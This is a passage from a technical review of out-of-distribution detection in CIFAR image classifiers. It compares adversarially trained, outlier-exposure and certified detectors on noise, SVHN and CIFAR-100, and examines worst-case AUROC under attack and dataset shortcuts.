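Training rewards correct labels and high density on photographs, and it lowers the density of images sampled from the model. The sampler typically starts from uniform noise and repeatedly moves the image towards higher density, adding a little randomness at each step. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that adversarial training is similar, since it also generates images by following a gradient and then trains the network on them. JEM-0 keeps 40.5% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5, compared with zero for the plain model and about 70% for AT0.5.

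JEM-0 is very confident on noise even though its sampler starts from noise. This may be because the sampling changes the density, and MSP does not depend on the density. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the density by $e^c$ and leaves the softmax unchanged. With two classes, for example, logits of 5 and 0 give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do logits of −5 and −10, although the density is about 22,000 times lower in the second case. A model can therefore assign noise a tiny density and still classify it with high confidence.

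The 11.8% is thus a result for MSP applied to JEM-0. Elflein and colleagues' results on noise suggest that the same network's density score could behave quite differently. On natural outliers, however, Grathwohl and colleagues found that the density score was weaker than MSP. Their model's AUROC was 89% on SVHN and 87% on CIFAR-100 with MSP, but 67% on both with the density score.

Those MSP figures agree with the 89.3% and 87.6% that Augustin and colleagues measured a year later, so the two evaluations are comparable. The main comparison in the 2019 paper used SVHN, CIFAR-100, celebrity faces and interpolated CIFAR-10 images, none of which exposes the weakness. Grathwohl and colleagues had written that JEM "does not confidently classify nonsensical images", but Augustin and colleagues say they could not confirm this.

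### Training on photographs also teaches a classifier to reject noise

All four models that trained on outliers scored between 99.5% and 99.9% on uniform noise. The outliers were photographs, so the models' low confidence on them carried over to noise, which they had not seen in training.

Outlier exposure and ACET helped less on natural outliers than on noise. Compared with the plain model, outlier exposure gained 4.5 points on noise and 2.6 on SVHN, but lost 0.2 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on the ImageNet photographs. ACET gained 4.9 points on noise but lost 3.2 on SVHN, and its smaller network may account for some of that loss.

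Training on outliers improves detection more broadly when models are also adversarially trained. AT0.5 and RATIO-0.5 have the same network, radius and augmentation, and differ mainly in the outlier term. Adding this term raised AUROC by 16.7 points on noise, 3.0 on SVHN and 5.5 on CIFAR-100, recovering most of what was lost through adversarial training. At radius 0.25, the gains were 5.3, 1.1 and 2.5 points. RATIO-0.25 matches the plain model's AUROC on CIFAR-100 and keeps 70.5% accuracy under attack.

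*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) compared two versions of ACET, one trained on photographs from Tiny Images and the other on uniform noise. The version trained on photographs did better on the standard outlier tests, as theory would suggest.

### The order reverses when CIFAR-100 is the training set

Augustin and colleagues repeated the experiment with classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 as the near outliers. They left out ACET because its training failed on both network sizes. Four of the remaining models show how much the choice of test matters.

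| Model | Accuracy | Uniform noise | Smoothed noise | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.5 | 73.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
| AT0.25 | 75.8 | 78.7 | 82.3 | 81.0 | 76.0 |
| AT0.5 | 70.6 | 58.5 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 73.0 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 74.4 | 99.6 | 91.1 | 84.5 | 73.2 |

RATIO-0.25 is 26 points better than the plain model on uniform noise, but 8 points worse on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on SVHN. Choosing between these two models by the noise test would therefore favor the one that more often confuses unfamiliar photographs with familiar ones. RATIO-0.25 even does worse on CIFAR-10 than AT0.25, which has the same radius but no outlier training.

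The plain model's AUROCs on the six outlier sets average 82.3%, but the paper's summary lists 84.0%, so one of the six may be ten points too low. If the error is in the uniform noise entry, the correct score there would be 83.2%. RATIO-0.25 would still be far ahead of the plain model on noise and behind it on CIFAR-10, but AT0.25 would no longer beat it on noise.

AT0.5 is again much worse on uniform noise than on smoothed noise, but this does not happen when the training set is SVHN. Trained on those house numbers, AT0.5 has an AUROC of 97.2% on uniform noise and 97.5% on smoothed noise, but only 88.5% on CIFAR-10 photographs. Adversarial training at this radius therefore does not always make a classifier confident on noise. The result depends on what the classifier learned to recognise, though the SVHN models also had a smaller network and milder augmentation.

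### How far the tests agree on a ranking

Augustin and colleagues give figures for the nine CIFAR-10 models but do not compare how the different tests rank them. Spearman's rank correlation, calculated here from those figures, is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. It is 0.84 between SVHN and CIFAR-100, 0.72 between uniform noise and CIFAR-100, and 0.66 between uniform noise and SVHN.

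Nine models are too few to show that these three numbers really differ. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the 0.72 at roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Even this wide interval assumes the models are a random sample, but several are variants of one another.

The agreement also comes almost entirely from the bottom of the ranking. M0.5, AT0.5 and JEM-0 are the three worst models on noise, SVHN and CIFAR-100, though AT0.5 trails ACET on SVHN by just 0.1 points. The other six models all score above 94% on noise. Among them, the noise ranking has a correlation of −0.21 with the SVHN ranking and 0.18 with the CIFAR-100 ranking, so in this experiment it doesn't help in choosing between them.

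Two of the six test sets in the paper's summary average are noise, and leaving them out changes the order of three pairs of models.

| Model | Average over all six sets | Average over the four natural sets |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.5 | 95.1 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 95.0 | 94.4 |
| ACET | 94.7 | 93.3 |
| Plain | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| AT0.25 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| AT0.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
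| M0.5 | 81.8 | 87.7 |
| JEM-0 | 75.0 | 88.8 |

ACET beats the plain model on average over all six sets but loses to it over the four natural-image sets. The order of M0.5 and JEM-0 also reverses, as does that of the two RATIO models. JEM-0 moves the most, from 14 points behind AT0.5 over all six sets to practically tied with it on natural images. The natural-image averages are calculated from the published AUROCs, and retraining the models might change the scores by more than some of these differences.

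### Measurements since 2020

Later studies confirm that adversarial training tends to weaken detection of natural outliers, but most don't test noise. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) collected robust classifiers from many research groups and ran MSP on the CIFAR-10 models, with CIFAR-100, SVHN and a set of textures as outliers. Models trained against $l_\infty$ perturbations generally did worse than the standard model. Those trained against $l_2$ perturbations were roughly comparable to it, and RATIO did better.

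The $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ models also differ in how large a perturbation they are trained against. The usual $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255 per colour value allows a perturbation with an $l_2$ length of up to $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the usual $l_2$ radius of 0.5. Extra training data helped the ordinary model detect outliers but did not bring a similar benefit to the robust models.

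Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) give more recent figures for this stronger kind of training in *HALO*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same ResNet18 design and tested them on six natural datasets, including MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For most methods they used GEN, a score related to the entropy of the softmax output, instead of MSP. ALOE has the same objective as RATIO but uses the $l_\infty$ norm. ATD trains a separate discriminator on the features of a robust classifier. Their own method, HALO, extends TRADES to outliers.

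| Method | Trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | no | 90.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| TRADES | yes | 71.7 | 80.1 | 51.6 |
| ALOE | yes | 73.8 | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| ATD | yes | 80.1 | 86.6 | 99.6 |
| HALO | yes | 83.4 | 94.6 | 92.3 |

TRADES is the only method in the table that did not train on outliers, and its AUROC on the handwritten digits of MNIST is close to chance. An adversarially trained classifier can therefore fail badly on far datasets other than noise. Among the robust methods, ATD beats HALO by 7 points on MNIST, which has the simplest images, but loses to it by 8 on SVHN. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's discriminator overfits to the simple digits.

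*RODEO* (2025) reports a similar reversal for detectors trained on CIFAR-100. RODEO, a robust detector that trains on generated outliers, reaches an AUROC of 99.7% on MNIST and 61.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.1% and 67.5% for an adversarially trained model with a distance-based score. RODEO scores almost 59 points higher on MNIST, the far dataset, but 6 points lower on CIFAR-10, the near one, much as RATIO-0.25 did against the plain model.

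Two other recent papers on adversarial training offer less direct evidence. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports averages over six natural datasets that include neither SVHN nor the other CIFAR dataset. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier) includes uniform noise, but its main results average it with Gaussian noise and six image sets. Its method perturbs only the outliers, as ACET does, because perturbing the CIFAR images as well made detection significantly worse. With MSP on CIFAR-100, the method's average AUROC was 86.1%, compared with 81.7% for ordinary outlier exposure.

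Ordinary classifiers are still tested on noise, SVHN and the other CIFAR dataset. *VOLTA* (2026) tests a CIFAR-100 model on all three and reports AUROCs of 90.2% on uniform noise, 84.7% on SVHN and 68.7% on CIFAR-10. None of these later papers gives separate results on all three sets for an adversarially trained CIFAR classifier, so the evidence for the 2020 noise failures still comes from a handful of models.

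### Possible causes of the noise failures

The cause of these failures is not established. Besides data augmentation, one possible cause is that adversarial training makes networks smooth out fine detail. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that robust networks had much smoother filters than standard ones, and that their first layer removed pixel-level Gaussian noise even though they had never trained on it. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) found that adversarial training made networks less sensitive to high-frequency noise, which changes sharply from pixel to pixel, and more reliant on coarse features.

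Such filtering would affect uniform noise much more than smoothed noise. The values in uniform noise have a standard deviation of 0.289, and averaging each value with its eight neighbours reduces this to 0.096, leaving an image much closer to a plain grey square. Smoothed noise would keep most of its contrast because its neighbouring pixels already have similar values. M0.5 scored 46.1% on uniform noise and 93.7% on smoothed noise, and JEM-0 scored 11.8% and 83.1%, so both models failed mainly on the noise that a smooth filter would flatten.

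However, flattening the noise does not by itself explain a confident prediction. A network that filters out noise could equally detect no features and give a low-confidence prediction. AT0.5 should also have smooth filters, since it had the same radius as M0.5, yet it did far better.

Lower confidence on ordinary photographs could also contribute, since noise can then outrank them at a lower confidence score. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) describes this tendency in adversarially trained models, and Croce and colleagues found most $l_\infty$ models underconfident on CIFAR-10 itself. This could help explain why robust models as a group score worse than plain ones, but not the gap between M0.5 and AT0.5, which are about equally confident on photographs.

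Of these explanations, only augmentation addresses that gap, and the evidence for it is indirect because no two of the nine models differ in augmentation alone. Augustin and colleagues used simpler augmentation on a subset of ImageNet, and there their model scored 88.2% on noise, while the ready-made model from Mądry's group with the same radius scored 95.9%. Training AT0.5 several times with AutoAugment and several times without it would show how much of the 37-point gap comes from augmentation and how much from chance.

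## What happens when the outliers themselves are perturbed

Outlier exposure had the best average AUROC of the nine CIFAR-10 models on unmodified outliers. When Augustin and colleagues altered each outlier slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, outlier exposure's AUROC fell from 91.4% to 2.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 99.5% to 43.1% on uniform noise. AUROC on noise can therefore be a poor guide to AUROC on photographs when the outliers are attacked, as it can when they are unmodified.

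### Worst-case AUROC and its two bounds

Clean AUROC compares an in-distribution image with an outlier as it comes. Worst-case AUROC gives the outlier the highest score that any valid image within a radius $\varepsilon$ of it can reach:

$$\text{AUROC}_\varepsilon = \mathbb{P}\Big(s(x) > \max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon} s(z+\eta)\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{P}\Big(s(x) = \max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon} s(z+\eta)\Big)$$

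The in-distribution image $x$ is not perturbed. With MSP as the score, the maximum is the classifier's highest confidence on any image in the ball around $z$.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. An attack searches the ball and returns the most confident image it finds, but a better search might find one with a higher score. The AUROC after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, and Augustin and colleagues call their figures "empirical upper bounds". Certification instead calculates a number that the score provably cannot exceed anywhere in the ball. Using this number for every outlier gives a guaranteed lower bound on the worst-case AUROC.

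In the earlier example, the in-distribution scores were 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, the outlier scores were 0.95, 0.55 and 0.30, and the clean AUROC was seven ninths, or 78%. Suppose an attack raises the outlier scores to 0.97, 0.85 and 0.40, the true maxima are 0.98, 0.92 and 0.70, and a certificate proves upper limits of 0.995, 0.95 and 0.80. The AUROC is then 67% after the attack, 44% in the true worst case and 33% by the certificate. Of these three, a researcher would know only the 67% and the 33%.

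A detector that gives every image the same score has an AUROC of 50%, because every pair is a tie, and no attack can change that. A detector with a worst-case AUROC below 50% therefore does worse under attack than one that ignores the image.

### The nine CIFAR-10 models under attack

Augustin and colleagues attacked 1,024 images from each outlier set except the classroom photographs, of which they had 300. The $l_2$ radius was 1.0, the same as in the outlier term used to train ACET and RATIO. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about 0.018, or less than five of the 256 brightness levels.

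| Model | Uniform noise | Smoothed noise | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 43.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| ACET | 99.9 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 69.9 |
| M0.5 | 20.7 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 47.9 |
| AT0.5 | 62.0 | 67.9 | 62.0 | 48.5 |
| AT0.25 | 67.8 | 38.8 | 40.1 | 31.8 |
| JEM-0 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 7.3 | 19.2 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 99.8 | 88.9 | 81.3 | 71.9 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 99.8 | 89.4 | 81.1 | 73.0 |

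An AUROC of 0.0% means that practically every altered outlier received a higher confidence than practically every CIFAR-10 photograph. The plain model scored 0.0% on every outlier set except uniform noise.

It is unclear why the attack is less effective on noise in ordinary networks. When Augustin and colleagues attacked their plain model, the change they found looked like high-frequency noise and contained no recognisable features. Such a pattern may have less effect on an image that is already full of static. Consistent with this, outlier exposure fell to 0.0% on smoothed noise, which has little fine detail.

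Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 images alone improved the worst case considerably. On clean SVHN and CIFAR-100 images, the plain model beat AT0.25, which beat AT0.5, but the attack reversed that order on both datasets. On attacked uniform noise, AT0.25 stayed ahead of AT0.5, by 67.8% to 62.0%, but it trailed by 22 points on SVHN and 17 on CIFAR-100. Choosing between the two by their results on attacked noise would therefore favor the model that is much easier to fool with altered photographs.

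M0.5 again differed from AT0.5 mainly on uniform noise, where it scored 41 points lower. The gap was 5 points on SVHN and less than 1 on CIFAR-100.

The nine models now rank in the same order on SVHN and CIFAR-100, except that the two RATIO models swap places. The rank correlation between the two datasets, calculated from the published figures, is 0.98, compared with 0.84 on clean images. Uniform noise has a rank correlation of only 0.80 with either dataset.

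The models trained on perturbed outliers did best throughout, but even they detected noise far better than photographs. This gap grew when CIFAR-100 was the training set. RATIO-0.25 then kept an AUROC of 97.5% on attacked uniform noise, but only 42.6% on SVHN and 28.9% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it barely beat AT0.5, which was trained without outliers and scored 27.3%.

A method can score almost perfectly on attacked noise and still fail almost completely on attacked photographs. The most extreme case is with classifiers trained on SVHN, where outlier exposure scored 99.9% on attacked uniform noise but averaged 18.2% over all six outlier sets. Its average on the other five must have been about 2%.

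### What certification can guarantee

Attacks are especially unreliable on outliers. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, note that all the units in some layer of a ReLU network may output zero on an outlier. The network's output is then constant around that image, so an attack that follows the gradient of the confidence makes no progress, even though the confidence may be higher elsewhere in the ball. They found that some models looked much more robust until they also tested those models on altered images that had fooled other models.

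Their training method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), avoids the problem by using interval bound propagation to prove a bound on the confidence. If each colour value may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the input is a set of intervals, from which the method calculates an interval for every unit, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes $2a - 3b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.2, its largest possible value is $2(0.6) - 3(0.1) = 0.9$ and its smallest is $2(0.4) - 3(0.2) = 0.2$. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the interval for its output.

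At the last layer, the method obtains an upper bound $U_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{f_k}$ then gives

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{MSP}(z+\eta) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-U_{kl}}}$$

where $U_{kk} = 0$. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, confidence can't exceed about 15.5%. If the bounds on the differences are all 10, the limit is 99.96%, which is useless.

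The intervals tend to widen from layer to layer because the method lets every unit take its extreme value at once, even if no single image could produce all those extremes. As a result, the method gave no guarantee for networks without special training. ACET's guaranteed AUROC on uniform noise at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ was 0.0% because the method could not prove a higher value, although its AUROC under attack was 98.9%.

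GOOD therefore trains the network to make the bound itself small on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed the CIFAR images from this collection, but it still contained objects from CIFAR-10 classes. As a result, GOOD100, which minimizes the bound on every outlier, reduced the network's average confidence on CIFAR-10 to 49.6%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. As a compromise, GOOD80 minimizes the bound only on the 80% of outliers in each batch where it is already lowest, and trains for low confidence on the rest without perturbing them. Both versions label 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, as does the ordinary model with the same architecture.

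At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, GOOD80 has a guaranteed AUROC of 95.3% on uniform noise, 38.0% on SVHN and 42.3% on CIFAR-100. For GOOD100, the guarantees are 99.0%, 56.9% and 54.2%, so even the best guarantees on photographs are only a few points above the 50% that a constant score would achieve. They are still useful, because outlier exposure scored at most 3.7% on SVHN and 11.0% on CIFAR-100 after an attack, well below even GOOD80's guarantees.

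The guarantees on noise are strong in absolute terms as well. GOOD80's upper limit on confidence for noise averages 12.3%, close to the 10% minimum for ten classes. On SVHN, its actual confidence averages 13.3%, but the limit averages 67.5%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested a radius of 0.03, three times the training radius and close to the 8/255 that later papers use.

| Model | Noise, attacked | Noise, guaranteed | SVHN, attacked | SVHN, guaranteed | CIFAR-100, attacked | CIFAR-100, guaranteed |
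|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CCU | 100.0 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 86.3 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD80 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 33.1 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 32.6 |
| GOOD100 | 98.7 | 97.6 | 52.1 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 46.5 |

*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* introduces CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty). CCU adds simple density models of photographs and outliers to a classifier, and spreads its prediction evenly across the classes wherever the outlier density is much higher than the photograph density. Uniform noise is so far from photographs under these densities that the attack had no effect on AUROC. Near photographs the densities give little protection, and CCU did almost as badly as outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. CCU's proofs use a different measure of distance, which explains the zero guarantee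 on noise.

The radius also affects the ranking. On attacked CIFAR-100, ACET scored higher than GOOD100 at a radius of 0.01 (74.5% vs. 54.7%) but lower at 0.03 (34.5% vs. 47.9%).

Noise is not always easy to certify. At a radius of 0.01, GOOD80's guarantee is 95.3% on uniform noise but 59.4% on smoothed noise. Here too, which outliers are easy depends on the training data. When the training set is SVHN, GOOD100's guarantee at a radius of 0.03 is 98.1% on CIFAR-10 photographs but only 73.5% on smoothed noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that house numbers and smoothed noise are hard to tell apart because both are smooth.

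### Attacks on in-distribution images as well

An attacker can also make a detector reject an image it should accept. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, give the example of a stop sign altered so that a car's detector flags it and the car does not stop. They attack both kinds of image, lowering the scores of in-distribution images and raising those of outliers.

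The CIFAR tests of the defence ALOE, the $l_\infty$ counterpart of RATIO, used SVHN, textures and four sets of scene photographs, but not noise or the other CIFAR dataset. Perturbations within an $l_\infty$ radius of 1/255, a single brightness level, raised the false positive rate of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 by more than 95 percentage points. Under attack, ALOE improved AUROC over the previous best method by up to 58.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 46.6 on CIFAR-100.

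These gains depended on the small radius. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) retrained ALOE and other defences at a radius of 8/255, attacked them at the same radius, and compared them with their own detector, ATD. ATD's discriminator is trained on perturbed CIFAR images, perturbed photographs of food, and artificial features from a generator trained to fool it. The artificial features are not perturbed because the generator already makes them difficult.

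The table gives average AUROCs for CIFAR-10. HAT is a variant of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy, OpenMax is a score based on recalibrated logits, and the Mahalanobis score measures distance in the network's features.

| Method and score | No attack | CIFAR-10 attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
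| Adversarial training, MSP | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

ATD is the only method in the table whose AUROC stays above 50% when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images are attacked. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, its AUROC fell from 87.7% without an attack to 55.3% with both attacked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a longer attack on ATD than on most of its rivals, so a weaker test doesn't explain its lead.

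The averages cover eight datasets: MNIST, Tiny ImageNet, three of scenes, and one each of birds, flowers and household objects. Azizmalayeri and colleagues left out SVHN because they had used it to choose the best version of the discriminator during training, so it was no longer an independent test set. They did not test uniform noise.

Some results by dataset show another reversal. With OpenMax, an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model has almost the same clean AUROC on MNIST and CIFAR-100, 80.4% and 79.6%. After an attack on the outliers, its AUROC falls to 72.9% on MNIST and 43.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 66.9% and 60.6% for HAT. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore 6 points better than HAT on MNIST, the far dataset, but about 17 points worse on CIFAR-100, the near one.

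More recent work on robust detection, such as HALO (2025), has also relied mostly on natural images, so there are still few recent results to compare with the 2020 scores on adversarially perturbed noise.

### Which perturbations should count

Researchers disagree about how large the perturbation should be. Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise earlier papers for using tiny radii and argue that a change of 8/255 leaves an image looking the same. When Augustin and colleagues used robust models to push images towards another class, features of that class, such as pointed ears for cats, began to appear at an $l_2$ radius of 1.0. They question whether training should enforce robustness beyond that radius, because an outlier with cat features may deserve some confidence as a cat.

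These positions are compatible because the two norms allow different changes. A perturbation within the $l_\infty$ limit of 8/255 reaches the $l_2$ length of 1.74 calculated earlier only if it changes every colour value in the image by the full 8/255. An $l_2$ perturbation of length 1.0 can change a tenth of the colour values by about 15/255 each, which is enough to draw a faint feature in one place.

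An attacker can perturb the in-distribution images, the outliers, or both. Perturbing both effectively doubles the attacker's budget, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider attacks on only one side more reasonable in practice. Their result for attacks on both sides, the most dramatic in the paper, is therefore best read as a stress test.

To test how well a detector resists evasion, an attack must also target the detection score. OSAD, an earlier defence, had been tested with attacks that try to change the predicted class. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured a detection AUROC of 81.3% for OSAD under such an attack on CIFAR-10 images, and 54.4% when the attack targeted the detection score instead.

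Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, attack the classifier for a different purpose. They alter in-distribution images until the classifier mislabels them, then test whether 16 post-hoc detectors flag the results. In their test, a good detector should give these images low scores, whereas for Chen and colleagues a slightly altered image of a dog should still get a high score because it still shows a dog. A detector that flagged every slightly altered image would therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

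Lorenz and colleagues accept that altered images keep their original meaning and are not from a completely different distribution. But they argue that the alterations change which parts of a picture the classifier relies on, and that a detector meant to protect a classifier should flag such images. Most of the 16 detectors did not do so reliably. On CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent at 8/255, MSP had an AUROC of 43.6%, and the best detector, based on Mahalanobis distance, reached 84.5%.

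With DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, MSP was the best of all 16 detectors at 86.9%, and the Mahalanobis score fell to 79.6%. This is probably because DeepFool stops just across the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low, while projected gradient descent continues until the classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence. The choice of attack, like the choice of outliers, can therefore change which detector looks best.

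Whether a detector should flag an altered in-distribution image depends on whether the classifier still labels it correctly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, projected gradient descent succeeded against the ordinary classifier on 99.9% of images, so accepting those images would mean accepting wrong labels. But AT0.5 still labels about 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when attacked at its training radius. A detector that rejected every attacked image would discard these correct predictions, which adversarial training was meant to protect.

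## What SVHN and CIFAR-100 test, judged by simple baselines and dataset audits

A detector can reject SVHN's house numbers because of their colours and smooth backgrounds, without recognising that they show no animal or vehicle. CIFAR-100 offers fewer such shortcuts because its photographs come from the same collection as CIFAR-10's, so it tests more directly whether a detector can detect new classes. However, a few of its classes are so close to CIFAR-10's that it is unclear whether a detector should reject them.

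### A detector that uses only pixel values

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, tested how well a detector could do on standard outlier sets without any information about shapes or objects. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images, separately for each colour channel, and scored each image by the likelihood of its pixels.

They measured average precision. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers. Average precision is the mean of the precisions recorded each time another outlier turns up, as images are flagged in order from the lowest score. In the earlier example of six images, the outliers turn up first, second and fifth, so the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/5, and their average is 87%. A random score has an average precision roughly equal to the share of outliers in the mix.

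| Outliers for a CIFAR-10 pixel mixture | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 58.1 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 99.8 |
| iSUN scenes | 99.2 |
| One CIFAR-10 class held out | 11.2 |

For the last row, Ahmed and Courville removed one class from the training data, used its test images as outliers, and repeated this for all ten classes. Outliers make up a tenth of the test images, so chance is 10%, compared with about 50% when the two datasets are the same size. This makes the fall from 99% to 11% look somewhat larger than it is, but the pixel mixture still barely beats chance at detecting a new class within the same dataset.

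A classifier does better, with MSP averaging 34.9% on the held-out classes and 40.2% when the network also learned to predict an image's rotation. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports AUROC for a similar test that holds out several CIFAR-10 classes at once. MSP reached 91.8% on that test and 93.7% on SVHN. The classifier's confidence must therefore reflect more than pixel values.

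The resized images may be easy partly because of how they were prepared. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that faulty processing left artificial noise in the resized LSUN images, which makes detectors look much better than they are. On the cropped LSUN images, the pixel mixture performed close to chance. Ahmed and Courville found that most of these crops show patches of uniform colour and texture. The crops' pixel values lie well within CIFAR-10's range, so the mixture assigns them high likelihood. A score based only on the amount of edges in an image reached about 87.5% on the same crops.

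Ahmed and Courville also name SVHN as a dataset that low-level statistics can distinguish from CIFAR-10, but report no result for it. The pixel mixture could well fail on SVHN, since house numbers, like the LSUN crops, vary less in colour than CIFAR-10's photographs. An edge count might work better. SVHN may be an easy test even if the pixel mixture fails on it, because no single simple score passes every easy test.

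### New classes and new appearance, tested separately

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, separated semantic shift from covariate shift using DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in several styles. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes. They could then change only the classes, using photographs of the other 172, or only the style, using sketches of the original 173.

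The table gives AUROCs for MSP, the Mahalanobis score and DeConf-C, which the paper introduces. DeConf-C uses a network that divides its class scores by a learned number for each image, and its out-of-distribution score is the largest class score before the division. None of the three methods used outliers for training or tuning.

| Outliers | New classes | New style | MSP | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
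|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | yes | no | 75.1 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches | no | yes | 75.5 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches | yes | yes | 81.8 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Quick line drawings | no | yes | 78.8 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
| Quick line drawings | yes | yes | 80.5 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Uniform noise | yes | yes | 54.7 | 99.8 | 99.3 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that semantic shift on its own is the hardest to detect. Their results for DeConf-C clearly support this, but with MSP, new classes and new sketches were about equally hard to detect, and uniform noise was the hardest. The difficulty of a test therefore depends on the detection score as well as the kind of shift.

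DeConf-C scored 96.9% on line drawings of known classes and 97.4% on line drawings of new classes. The new classes add only half a point, so nearly all of the result comes from the drawing style. On photographs of new classes, DeConf-C did worse than MSP, so the 97.4% should not be read as evidence that it is excellent at detecting new classes.

SVHN resembles the rows where both class and style change, and CIFAR-100 is closest to the first row. This difference can matter a lot for the Mahalanobis score. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, Hsu and colleagues measured its AUROC on SVHN at 98.0%, 10 points above MSP. On DomainNet's new classes, its AUROC was barely above chance and 21 points below MSP. The two experiments use different networks and image sizes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

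Researchers disagree about how hard SVHN is. Hsu and colleagues added it as a difficult test because generative models assign it high likelihood. Zhang and colleagues consider it easier than CIFAR-100 because it differs from CIFAR-10 in meaning and low-level statistics. Both views are reasonable, since a density model can fail on the same low-level differences that help a classifier.

### What a detector learns from house numbers

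SVHN can become almost trivial to detect when the detector is given one word describing it. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to compare each image with a list of words. With only the ten CIFAR-10 class names, CLIP separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 96.9%. Adding the word "number" to describe the outliers raised this to 99.95%. With CIFAR-100 as the outlier set, adding its hundred class names raised AUROC from 89.2% to 94.7%.

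Training on SVHN images has a similar effect, but what the detector learns may be of little use on other datasets. In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 detectors with SVHN as the outliers instead of a broad set of photographs. One detector adds an eleventh "background" class for outliers and uses the probability of that class as its score. Another learns to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from the outliers and shares its network with a classifier. The table gives their AUROCs, along with those of an ordinary classifier and of outlier exposure trained on 80 Million Tiny Images.

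| Detector | Training outliers | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | Uniform noise | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | none | 91.9 | 87.8 | 91.6 | 87.7 | 78.3 |
| Outlier exposure | Tiny Images | 99.5 | 94.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
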